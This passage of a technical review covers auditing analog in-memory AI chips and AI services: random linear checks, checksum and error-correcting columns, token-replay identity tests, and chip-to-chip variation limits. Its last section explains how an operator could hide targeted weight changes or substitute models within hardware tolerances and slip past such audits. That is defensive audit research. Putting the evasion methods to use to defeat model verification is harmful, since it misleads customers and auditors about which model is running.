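On an honest chip, T averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 8,192) = 128. A change whose norm is a fraction c of the norm of the weights adds 8,192 × (c/0.05)² on average. A change of about 1.1% therefore raises T by three standard deviations, or 384. If the limit is set three standard deviations above the honest average, it catches a change of that size only about half the time. To be caught nearly every time, a change must raise T by another three standard deviations, which requires a c of about 1.5%.

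This assumes that the auditor knows the size of the errors exactly. If the 0.05 is uncertain by 5%, its square is uncertain by about 10%, and an honest chip could have a T about 840 higher than expected. A change must reach about 1.6% to match that uncertainty, and about 2% once the auditor also allows three standard deviations for chance. Checking more weights would reduce the effect of chance but not the uncertainty about the size of the errors. The auditor would do better to measure more honest chips or compare the chip with its own earlier record.

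| What the auditor knows | Change needed, as a share of the norm |
|---|---|
| The exact alternative | 1% gives a separation of 18 standard deviations |
| The exact size of honest errors, but not the change | About 1.1% |
| The size of honest errors to within 5%, but not the change | About 1.6% or more |

Errors that depend on the inputs affect the test for a known alternative much less than the test for an unknown change. Filippeschi and colleagues' best model still left an error of 1.5% in the outputs, so a measurement error could easily look like an unknown change of 1% or 2% in the weights. In the test for a known alternative, only a small part of a measurement error counts towards the score, unless the error happens to resemble the difference between the two versions.

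One-bit MRAM makes the auditor's task easier because its weights can't each be changed by a small amount, such as 1%. With two cells per weight, a 5% variation in the cells causes an error of about 8.5% in the weight, while changing a weight from +1 to −1 shifts it by more than 20 times that error. An auditor who can estimate single weights would therefore see each change separately.

### Random linear checks

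Measuring every weight takes time, and repeating each calculation digitally takes computing power. Freivalds' algorithm tests whether a product of two matrices is correct without recalculating it. To check whether AB = C, the auditor picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n×n matrices, this takes work proportional to n², compared with n³ for standard multiplication. If each number in r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and k independent checks with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

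*Maverick* (2026) points out that the method saves no work for a single input, because combining the weights takes as much work as multiplying them by the input. But an auditor who tests the same weights many times has to combine them only once. In the 2×2 crossbar, let r be (1, 2), so the auditor adds the first output to twice the second. The combined weights are 3 + 2×2 = 7 for the first input and 1 + 2×4 = 9 for the second. For the input (1, 2), they give 7 + 2×9 = 25, which matches the combined outputs, 5 + 2×10. If the chip returned 6 and 9 instead of 5 and 10, the combined outputs would be 24 and the check would fail. With r = (1, 1), the two errors would have cancelled and the wrong answer would have passed.

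With real numbers, r can be drawn from a normal distribution. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) proves that a wrong product then passes with probability zero in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding leaves a small difference even when the product is correct, so the check needs a tolerance.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, set the tolerance at three times the largest difference they recorded when running correct multiplications on a GPU. In one test with a tolerance of 0.000606, a correct product gave a difference of 0.000306 and passed, while the same product with one flipped bit gave 0.00201 and failed. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested such a check by altering single outputs on three types of processor. The check detected none of the alterations that were half the size of the tolerance,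 60% to 82% of those equal to it, and all of those at least 1.5 times as large.

Tripling the largest honest difference would give a very loose tolerance on an analog chip. Suppose 64 columns each have an independent error of 0.48 units, as in the earlier example with 64 active rows. If r consists of random +1s and −1s, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.48 × √64 = 3.8 units. Even a tolerance of three standard deviations is then 11.5 units, compared with 1.4 units when each column is checked separately. The random check saves computation, but analog hardware is usually more limited by precision, and combining the columns reduces precision further.

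The auditor can recover most of that precision by basing the prediction on the chip's estimated effective weights instead of the specified ones, because the fixed errors then largely cancel. If the remaining noise is 0.01 units per column, the tolerance falls to about 0.24 units before ADC rounding, and a single flipped bit would stand out when its row is active. As with any chip record, the auditor must first compare the effective weights with the specification.

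The random numbers must also stay unknown until the chip has produced its result. Alpay and Başaran showed that someone who knew them in advance could change the output by 50% of its norm and still pass the check. They therefore compute the random numbers, r, from a hash of the claimed output, so nobody can know them before committing to an answer.

### Checksum columns

A checksum column builds a fixed version of this check into the array. Each of its cells stores the sum of the weights in the same row, so the column's output should equal the sum of the other columns' outputs. In the 2×2 crossbar, the row sums are 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5. For the input (1, 2), the checksum column gives 5 + 10 = 15, which matches the total of the two outputs. This is the random check with r fixed at (1, 1), so it misses errors that cancel when the outputs are added.

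*Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of checksums to reduce this problem. The first adds the columns within a crossbar, and the second adds matching columns across several crossbars. If a single column is faulty, the first set identifies its crossbar and the second identifies its position within that crossbar. The circuit can then correct the output by adding the missing amount.

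In simulations with 4-bit weights, when the checksums covered all four bits, they detected 99.9% of the errors in arrays of ferroelectric transistors and about 96.7% in RRAM arrays. When they covered only two bits, they detected about half. Covering all four bits required 112% to 225% more cells, depending on how many crossbars shared a set of checksums.

These tests required the two totals to match, which would rarely happen on an MRAM array with ordinary variation. One-bit cells make the problem worse because a single cell can't hold the sum of 64 weights. The sum needs several columns for its binary digits, and the digital circuits multiply the output of the column for the 32s by 32. An error of 0.48 units in that column becomes 15 units, four times the combined error of the 64 columns it is supposed to check. On one-bit MRAM, storing the sums in digital memory and calculating the expected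 total digitally would be more precise.

A checksum shows that the columns are consistent with one another, not that they hold the claimed model. If someone writes a different network along with its own checksums, every check will pass. An auditor must therefore compare the checksums with values calculated from the weight file.

### Codes that allow for small errors

Ordinary error-correcting codes treat every difference as an error, but analog outputs always differ a little from their ideal values. *Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, 2020) develops codes that ignore errors up to a size δ and are designed to detect those above a larger limit Δ. As with a checksum, the designer adds columns so that the numbers in each row of the array follow certain linear rules. The outputs are the sum of those rows, each multiplied by its input, so the ideal outputs follow the same rules and a large violation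 reveals a large error.

With one checksum column and n columns in total, the smallest Δ is 2nδ. Ordinary errors of up to δ per column can together shift the check by nδ, so the circuit must accept any difference up to that size. Ordinary errors can also offset a large error by up to nδ, so the circuit is certain to detect a large error only if it exceeds 2nδ.

More check columns reduce the limit by dividing the array into smaller groups. Roth, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, give the general rule

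Δ/δ ≥ 2(hₘ + 1)

The height hₘ is the highest ratio, across all valid rows, of a row's largest entry to the entry m places below it when the entries are sorted by size. Detecting one large error requires m = 1, and locating it requires m = 2. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that with k weight columns and r check columns, no code can make h₁ smaller than k/r when r divides k. Simple groups with one checksum each reach this limit, so a more complex code would not improve the guarantee.

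The table applies this to 64 weight columns. It is based on the earlier tolerance of 1.4 units for a column with 64 active rows, and on the generous assumption that the check columns are equally accurate.

| Check columns | Smallest Δ, as a multiple of δ | Smallest error certain to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 182 units |
| 8 | 18 | 25 units |
| 32 | 6 | 8.4 units |
| 64 | 4 | 5.6 units |

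A column with 64 active rows can't produce a sum above 64, so the guarantee for one check column is useless here. Even duplicating every column guarantees detection only of errors above 5.6 units, while one flipped bit changes the sum by 1. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the ordinary errors have the same sign. If they are independent, a check will often detect smaller errors. These codes therefore suit sudden large faults, such as a short circuit, but not small changes in the weights. Locating an error is harder than detecting one, and *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* (2026) studies the lower limit on Δ/δ for locating it.

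### Tests with a single input

Chips in use can't stop for long tests, so several groups have designed tests that need only one input. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Khezeli, Zarandi and Cheshmikhani, 2024) describes one such test, which applies the maximum voltage to every row of a 128×128 array. The method compares the four lowest bits of each column's 8-bit reading with stored values and rewrites any column that doesn't match. In simulations, this kept the accuracy of three image classifiers close to that of fault-free versions.

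The test requires an exact match. On MRAM with 5% variation, 46% of columns with 128 active rows give the wrong integer, so the stored values would have to come from the chip, not the weight file. Even then, about 4% of the columns, or about five in an array of 128, might lie close enough to a rounding threshold to change between readings. The test also measures only each column's total, so it would not detect a swap of the 2 and the 4 in the second column of the small crossbar, which leaves the total at 6.

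Ahmed and Tahoori's one-shot method tests a whole network at once. They adjust an image until the intact network's output scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then run the same image on the chip and calculate the KL divergence between a normal distribution with the chip's average μ and standard deviation s and one with the intended values:

D = log(1/s) + (s² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

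If the chip's scores have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.05, D is 0.0075. The thresholds in their tests ranged from 0.0001 down to 0.0000001, so the chip would fail by a wide margin.

Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 chips for each type and level of error, with networks of up to 201 layers. For image classifiers, the test detected variation of 1% or more in every case, and nearly all cases in which 0.05% or more of the stored bits had flipped. This sensitivity is a problem for an auditor because the test counts any variation as a fault. An MRAM chip running the correct model would fail if it had 5% variation. The auditor would have to set the threshold using chips that run the correct model, and the published detection rates would no longer apply.

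The follow-up method in *Few-Shot Testing* uses an image optimized to make the intact network's scores as similar as possible, and raises an alarm when the scores spread out. Ahmed and Tahoori again report 100% coverage in simulation. Networks with few outputs need several random variations of the image, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the spread. Both methods reduce the scores to one or two numbers, which many different networks could match. An auditor who keeps all 1,000 scores from the same image would have far more to compare.

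### Watermark columns

Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, add a watermark made of two columns that hold a fixed pattern instead of network weights. The array's owner can check that these columns produce the expected currents while the array runs. Rahman and Burleson simulated the watermark together with a second protection, which uses a secret key to change which row each input reaches. In a 256×128 array, the two together increased delay by 5.5% and power by 9.8%. The paper does not report how often the watermark would detect tampering.

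A watermark can help show who made an array or whether someone has replaced it. It is weak evidence of which model the array holds, because an operator can rewrite all the other columns and leave the two watermark columns unchanged. The secret key affects the auditor more directly, because without it the bits read from the cells are in the wrong order and their hash won't match the weight file, even if every weight is correct.

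## Identifying the model from its answers

Reading cells and measuring arrays require direct access to the chip. An auditor who can only use the chip through a service can still test the identity claim by sending inputs and reading the answers. The auditor runs the digital specification on an ordinary computer with the same inputs and compares the answers. Some answers will differ even if the chip runs the right model, so the auditor has to distinguish differences that the hardware causes from those that another model would cause.

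### The hypothesis test

The null hypothesis is that the answers come from the specified model on a working chip, with the errors normal for such chips. The alternative is that they come from another model or an altered version of the specified one. The auditor can err by rejecting a working chip that runs the specified model (a false alarm) or by accepting a different or altered model (a miss).

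Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define the integrity of an AI service in similar terms. For every input x in the expected workload, they require

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here M* is the model the customer paid for, S is whatever serves the request, D is a distance between their output distributions, and ε is the tolerance. On an analog chip, ε must be at least as large as the distance that hardware error alone creates, so a substitute closer to M* than that will pass.

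A made-up example shows how many inputs a test needs. Suppose an honest chip disagrees with the reference on 3% of inputs (p₀), and a substitute model on the same kind of chip disagrees on 5% (p₁). To keep both false alarms and misses at 1%, the auditor needs about

n = [2.326 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

inputs, where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds 1% of the time. This gives about 2,040 inputs. An honest chip would then disagree on about 61 of them and the substitute on about 102, and the auditor would reject the claim above 79. If the substitute disagreed on 4% instead of 5%, the test would need about 7,270 inputs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

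### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Language models need a different comparison, because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore produce different texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes this randomness by having the operator and the auditor use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

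The method relies on a common way of picking tokens. The model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The software adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the text is, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

With a shared seed, both parties have the same gᵢ, so only a difference in the logits can make them pick different tokens. The auditor feeds the operator's text through the reference model, works out which token the reference would have picked at each position, and calculates

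δ = z(auditor's token) − z(operator's token)

Suppose T is 1 and the auditor finds these values for three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The auditor picks B. If the operator also reported B, δ is 0. If the operator reported A, δ is 0.1, which a small numerical error could explain. If the operator reported C, δ is 2.4, which is much harder to explain. A single token proves little, so Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme values, average δ over many tokens, and compare the average with results from trusted hardware.

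Researchers tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts for each. The honest runs used two types of GPU, two ways of dividing the work and two software packages. In most of these runs, over 98% of the tokens matched the reference. When the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits, 92% to 93% still matched, so most of the altered model's tokens did not reveal the change.

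Averaging scores over more tokens made the altered model easier to distinguish from the honest one. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random batch from the altered model scores higher than a random honest batch (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.53 with one token, 0.978 with 100 and 0.9993 with 300. A milder change, storing the model's record of the text in 8 bits, took about 3,000 tokens to reach 0.998.

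Much of the evidence is in the size of δ, and counting mismatched tokens worked less well. Without a shared seed, the auditor can measure how improbable the text is under the reference model, but detecting some changes then takes 5 to 10 times as many samples. The auditor doesn't need a seed if the operator sets the temperature to zero, because the model then always picks the token with the highest logit.

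The test would be faster still if the chip reported some internal values. In a second method, the operator sends a compressed version of the model's internal values for each token. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression of the model with an AUC of 0.9997.

### How mixed hardware hides a small change

For an auditor of analog chips, the most important result in *DiFR* concerns the honest runs. When the auditor and the operator used the same GPU type and software, about 99.9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched. When the operator used the other GPU type, 97% matched. Karvonen and colleagues then pooled honest runs from both types to set the threshold, as an auditor who accepts either type might.

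With the pooled threshold, an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was undetectable at a 1% false-alarm rate even with 10,000 tokens, whereas a few thousand tokens were enough with matched hardware. The altered runs were the same in both cases, but with the pooled threshold they fell within the wider range of honest results.

One software package deviated so much that the researchers left it out of the pool. When they included it, the 8-bit change also became hard to detect. They conclude that the user has to decide whether such a difference counts as noise or a deviation worth flagging.

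A different measure can sometimes detect changes that pooling hides. In the pooled test, the temperature change was still detectable from the improbability of the text, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere. Averaging only the most extreme values of δ restored detection of a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens. An auditor should therefore try several measures, using honest hardware to set a separate threshold for each.

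### The same test on an analog chip

Nobody appears to have published this test on analog hardware, so what follows is inference. *ALPINE* (2022) describes multiplication with phase-change memory as comparable to 4-bit digital arithmetic, or to 8-bit with better devices. An analog chip running the claimed model may therefore produce errors as large as those from the compression that Karvonen and colleagues detected within 300 tokens. A threshold set on GPUs could reject that chip just as quickly.

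MRAM may be no better. Roy and Shanbhag put the upper limit on the SNDR of resistive arrays at 18 to 22 dB, which is 2.7 to 3.4 bits by the usual conversion for ADCs, (SNDR − 1.76) / 6.02. The comparison is rough because the conversion assumes a particular test signal, and a network can average out some of the error.

The range of answers to expect from a chip running the claimed model depends on the chip's noise. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to tolerate analog noise and tested it on choosing the right ending for a short text. Accuracy was 78.91% without noise, 77.65% with 1% noise, 75.34% with 4% and 67.71% with 6.7%. Two models must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, so the noisiest version gave a different answer from the noise-free version on at least 11% of the questions. A disagreement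 threshold that allowed for this would be far too loose for a chip with 1% noise.

Feng and colleagues found that diffusion language models withstand 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write one token at a time. The range of results expected from a chip running the declared model should therefore be narrower for diffusion models, but an auditor would have to adapt the replay to the order in which they fill in tokens.

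Setting the threshold using analog chips would prevent the false alarms but bring back the pooling problem. A GPU auditor can get a matching card, but no two analog chips have the same errors. The closest equivalent is a digital simulation that uses the chip's own effective weights, which someone must have measured.

### The limit set by differences between chips

The example with 2,040 inputs assumed that every honest chip disagrees with the reference on exactly 3% of inputs. Suppose the rate instead varies from chip to chip, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. To accuse only 1% of honest chips, the auditor must set the threshold at 3% + 2.326 × 1%, or about 5.3%, even with unlimited inputs. A substitute that disagrees on 5% will then pass.

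If the substitute's rate also varies by 1 point between chips, it will exceed the threshold on about 37% of them. Lowering the threshold to 4% would catch 84% of substitutes but would also wrongly flag 16% of chips running the correct model. Testing more inputs measures each chip's rate more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between chips.

The table shows how the required number of inputs grows with the spread, for the same average rates of 3% and 5% and the same 1% limits on both mistakes.

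| Standard deviation between chips | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,040 |
| 0.2 points | 2,600 |
| 0.3 points | 4,000 |
| 0.4 points | 15,400 |
| 0.43 points or more | No number is enough |

The limit of 0.43 points is the 2-point gap divided by 2 × 2.326. Real chips could easily exceed it. Accuracy had a spread of 3.2 points across Liu and colleagues' simulated MRAM arrays and a range of 1.3 points across Raghav and colleagues' five capacitor chips. Accuracy and disagreement with a reference are different measures, but large differences in one suggest differences in the other.

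The auditor should therefore measure the spread between chips before running a long test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a small pilot run to predict how difficult an audit of a digital service will be. For analog hardware, the pilot must cover many chips, because 10,000 answers from one chip contain no information about the others. Even five chips would leave the estimated standard deviation uncertain by about 35%.

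With 99 honest chips for comparison, the auditor does not need to assume a normal distribution. An honest chip from the same production has a 1 in 100 chance of deviating more than all 99, so rejecting only chips that do keeps the false alarm rate at 1%.

### Comparing a chip with its own record

The limit no longer applies if the auditor has a trusted record of the answers this particular chip gave when it held the specified model. Most of the chip's error stays the same from run to run, so it should repeat nearly all of those answers, including the wrong ones. This example assumes that read noise changes 0.5% of them.

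The recorded answers disagree with the reference on 3% of inputs, and the substitute's answers disagree with the reference on 5%, so the substitute must disagree with the record on at least 2%. In the worst case, the substitute repeats all of the chip's own errors and disagrees with the record on only 2% of inputs. Telling 2% from 0.5% takes about 1,070 inputs. If the substitute differs from the reference on other inputs instead, it disagrees with the record on about 8%, and about 125 inputs are enough.

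The spread between chips does not affect either calculation, because the auditor compares the chip only with itself. If an honest chip disagreed with the reference on 5% of inputs, a count of disagreements would not distinguish it from the substitute. The record would still distinguish them unless the substitute made the same errors on the same inputs. The comparison requires that the record stay valid as the chip warms up and ages, and that the auditor know which chip is answering.

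### Making permitted set-ups part of the claim

Auditors of digital services face a similar problem, because honest operators run the same model in different ways. When Karvonen and colleagues tested public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, two deviated from the reference at least partly because they used an older conversation format. An auditor has to say in advance which of these differences are acceptable.

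Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took a step in this direction with a test that needs only text. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from the reference model, and measures how similar they are:

distance = (similarity within the reference) + (similarity within the service) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

The similarity of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same token or character. If two answers from the same source match at 24% of positions on average, and answers from different sources at 18%, the distance between the sources is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. The distance averages zero when the two models are identical. The auditor then simulates the test with answers from the reference alone to find how large a distance chance can produce.

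With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also used it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so a service failed only if its answers fitted neither version. Eleven services failed, including one whose answers differed from the reference about as much as those of an entirely different model.

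*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule for AI coding services. A claim names a model and a list of permitted set-ups, such as particular system prompts, reasoning modes and number formats. The auditor measures the model in each set-up and rejects the claim only if the service fits none of them.

For the model Qwen3.5-27B, testing against the default set-up alone wrongly flagged honest services in 68.6% of audits. Testing the same evidence against all nine permitted set-ups cut this to 1.4%. Across six combinations of model and testing software, the average false-alarm rate for testing against a single set-up rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when audits were four times as long, because a longer test is also better at detecting harmless differences.

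Listing the permitted set-ups worked better than widening the tolerance around the default, because the claim then did not cover the gaps between set-ups. Three permitted set-ups differed from the default by a median of 4.6 to 13.5 standardized units, while three altered versions of the model differed by only 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest service therefore missed all three altered versions, and it caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

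### Applying the rule to a fleet of chips

For analog hardware, each entry in the list can be one chip under one set of permitted conditions. A fleet of 100 chips, each with records at three temperatures and for two calibration versions, would have 600 entries. A single entry must fit all the evidence, so the claim fails if the answers about digits fit only chip 12 and those about faces fit only chip 40. Lu and colleagues tested this requirement on a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B running in a permitted set-up. They detected the 4-bit version in every audit with the requirement, but in only 66.7% of audits when each type of evidence could be matched to a different entry.

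A longer list makes substitutes harder to catch. Lu and colleagues prove that for any test with a false-alarm limit α,

P(substitute rejected) ≤ α + smallest distance to a permitted set-up

The distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event over the whole audit. If one of the 100 chips gives honest answers that are statistically identical to the substitute's, the distance is zero, and no test with a 1% false-alarm limit can reject the substitute more than 1% of the time.

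Knowing which chip is answering shortens the list from 600 entries to six. Lu and colleagues prove that an auditor can drop entries that conflict with an observable fact without raising the false-alarm rate. A serial number could be such a fact if the operator can't fake it.

Temperature varies continuously, so the records can't cover every value. The same paper bounds the resulting increase in the false-alarm rate by L × h × √n, where h is the largest distance from any setting to the nearest measured one, L describes how fast the answers change with the setting, and n is the number of independent units in the audit. Records at 20, 40 and 60 °C give an h of 10 degrees within that range. An audit with four times as many units would need records twice as close together to keep the same bound.

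An auditor with no chip records might instead remove the error that all the answers share. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for digital services that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The method first scores how much less likely each answer is under the claimed model than that model's normal output. It then adjusts a single temperature setting until the scores average zero, and counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations too high. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model leaves individual outliers.

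When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of raising an alarm in 13 of 16 tests. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of the main substitutes at the 10% substitution rate when they had to accept the same range of honest settings. Analog error might also shift all the answers together, since it mostly changes close choices between tokens, as a higher temperature does. But the error depends on the input, so some honest answers could stand out.

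### Which changes are hardest to detect

How hard a change is to detect depends mainly on how many answers it affects. The first two columns of the table summarize evidence from digital services, and the last column is an inference about analog chips.

| Change | Detection on digital hardware | Likely requirement on an analog chip |
|---|---|---|
| Another architecture or model family | Gao and colleagues detected every such swap | Answers alone, with a threshold from honest chips |
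| A retrained model, such as an earlier release | About 75% for the closest pairs in the same study | Many inputs, and a chip record if chips vary widely |
| A light fine-tune | More than 50% after 42 training steps | A chip record or specially chosen inputs |
| A small edit | At most 8.3% for the closest blends that Lu and colleagues tested with one method | Inputs that trigger the edit, or access to the cells |

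A swap to a different model is relatively easy to detect. *KBF* (2026) tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge, and it detected all 155 substitutions it tried without rejecting any of 16 honest controls. However, the method's reliability depends on which set-ups are permitted. Lu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged an honest service in 67.5% of audits when the operator switched to a permitted reasoning mode.

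Earlier releases of the claimed model are harder to detect because they often share its training data and design. In one set of tests, *API-TAIL* had a 69% chance of detecting a previous release that answered 10% of requests through one provider, but no chance when the same release ran on its developer's own platform. It was certain to detect a model from another family. Detection can therefore depend as much on how an operator runs a substitute as on which model it is.

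Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on code and could still detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. This helps an auditor who doesn't know what the training was for. On an analog chip, though, this small change would have to stand out from the hardware error, and noise-aware training may make the change even smaller.

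The weights of the blends in the table came mostly from the claimed model, with up to 25% from its predecessor. Using more test prompts hardly improved detection. An edit aimed at a few inputs can be even harder to detect. The altered classifier in the earlier example misreads only a road sign that makes up 0.1% of inputs, so a random test needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including the sign. A chip running the claimed model would already differ from the reference on about 90 of those inputs, so one more difference would not reveal the edit.

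An auditor who suspects a particular alternative can do much better by choosing the inputs. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), a useful test input for a classifier must get the same answer after minor changes to the model, but a different answer from unrelated models. The paper's method moves each input a calculated distance, large enough to meet the first condition and small enough to meet the second. Analog error would raise the minimum distance, and on a very noisy chip there might be no suitable distance.

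Suppose the auditor finds inputs on which an honest chip disagrees with the reference 10% of the time and a chip running the suspected substitute disagrees 60% of the time. Fewer than 20 such inputs would be enough to tell the two apart. Even if both rates varied from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 10 points, enough inputs could still separate them, because 2.3 standard deviations above 10% is 33%, and 2.3 below 60% is 37%. If the model has been edited to respond differently only to a trigger the auditor can't guess, comparing the stored bits with the weight file is still the better test.

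## What a dishonest operator could hide within the tolerance

The tolerances described so far come from chips whose errors are accidental. An operator who wants to change a model's behaviour could choose the errors instead, and chosen errors can change it far more than accidental ones of the same size. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) cites earlier research warning that attackers could use the imprecision of such hardware to conceal malicious changes. That research also called for new ways to tell harmless errors from malicious ones.

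### Random and aligned errors

Even when every weight is within its tolerance, the deviations can add up to a larger change in the output than any one of them would cause alone. Suppose four weights may each be off by up to 0.03 and the input is (1, −1, 1, 1). Deviations of +0.03, +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03 change the output by 0.03 − 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 0. Deviations of +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 and +0.03 are also within the limit, but they change the output by 0.12 because each has the same sign as its input.

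For a column of N weights, the change in the output is the sum of δᵢxᵢ, where δᵢ is the deviation of weight i and xᵢ is its input. Suppose every deviation has size ε and every input is +1 or −1. If the signs of the deviations are random, the change has a standard deviation of ε√N, but if each deviation has the same sign as its input, the change is εN.

| Weights in the column | Typical change, random deviations of 0.03 | Change, aligned deviations of 0.03 |
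|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 3.8 | 492 |

If the 1,024 weights are each +1 or −1, the correct output typically has a size of about 32. Aligned deviations of only 3% can therefore shift the output by nearly that much.

The auditor can't detect this danger from the size of the deviations. Squaring removes their signs, so both patterns have the same total squared error, which is the measure the auditor would use to look for an unknown change in the weights. Other test inputs may not help much either. For an unrelated input, the aligned deviations add up as random ones would, so the output of the 1,024-weight column typically changes by 0.96, the same as on an honest chip.

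### The worst case within a bound

*Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) measures how much damage small deviations can do to a whole network. It simulates memories with two bits per cell (so not MRAM) and assumes that the hardware reads each cell after writing it and corrects the value until it is close enough, so that no weight is off by more than 0.03.

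They looked for the lowest accuracy within that bound by drawing 100,000 random sets of deviations and keeping the worst result. They also used optimization to search for the set that reduced accuracy the most.

| Network and images | Accuracy without deviations | Worst of 100,000 random sets | Worst found by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
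| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the random trials took 90 hours and the optimization took 20 minutes. The 1,024-weight column shows why random trials miss the worst case. The largest of 100,000 random changes would be a little over four standard deviations, or about 4 units, compared with 31 units for aligned deviations.

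A tighter bound helps, but it has to be very tight. To keep the worst-case loss of accuracy to about 5 points, Yan and colleagues had to reduce the bound from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. When ResNet-18 sorted images into 200 classes, its worst-case accuracy was below 20% even with a bound of 0.001.

Training the networks against worst-case deviations worked well only for the simplest, LeNet, whose worst-case accuracy rose to 98.26%. ResNet-18 reached only 34.84% on CIFAR-10 and 7.41% on the 200-class dataset. A follow-up paper, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), combined this training with a form of random noise and improved worst-case accuracy by up to 33%.

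The follow-up also found that about 65% of the weights in the worst version of LeNet were either unchanged or changed by the limit of 0.03. Natural variation would rarely produce this pattern, so an auditor who can estimate single weights should check how the deviations are distributed as well as how large they are. A subtler change might not leave such an obvious pattern.

### From bad luck to deliberate change

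This research is about safety when errors occur by chance. Yan and colleagues advise manufacturers of safety-critical systems to consider testing every chip instead of a sample, since one chip might happen to have a disastrous combination of errors. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, a talk that summarizes this line of work, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the extreme cases "may be exceedingly rare" and suggest designing for the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach.

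That target is sensible for a manufacturer, because the chance that 1,024 random signs all line up with an input is negligible, at 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. But an operator who can set the deviations can line them up deliberately, so that probability no longer applies.

A dishonest operator would want to keep overall accuracy high, since any performance test would reveal a collapse. If deviations of 0.03 can make a network misclassify every test image, they can probably also change its answers to a few chosen inputs while leaving most others alone, though Yan and colleagues did not test this. The simulated attacks on TAO, described earlier, sometimes changed a model's answer within theoretical error bounds, but never within measured thresholds. However, those thresholds were for GPUs, and an analog chip would need much looser ones.

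### Why MRAM leaves less room

An operator can't write a small deviation into a one-bit cell, because the 5% variation around each state comes from manufacturing. The operator can only flip whole bits, which the auditor can see by reading the cells. Layers that run in ordinary digital arithmetic have finely adjustable weights, but the auditor can require those to match the specification exactly.

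A network stored in one-bit cells is still sensitive to variation. In simulations of one-bit resistive memory, *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025) found significant drops in accuracy at 5% variation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and at 10% for ResNet-18 on a 100-class dataset. A harmful pattern of variation could therefore still exist on an MRAM chip, but the operator would have no way to write it.

Someone in the factory might have more influence. In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) consider an insider who tampers with the manufacture of SOT-MRAM chips to cause defects. A junction's resistance depends exponentially on the thickness of its insulating film, so a small change in thickness during manufacturing can change the resistance a lot. But they flip bits at random in their simulations and do not show that an insider could target particular weights.

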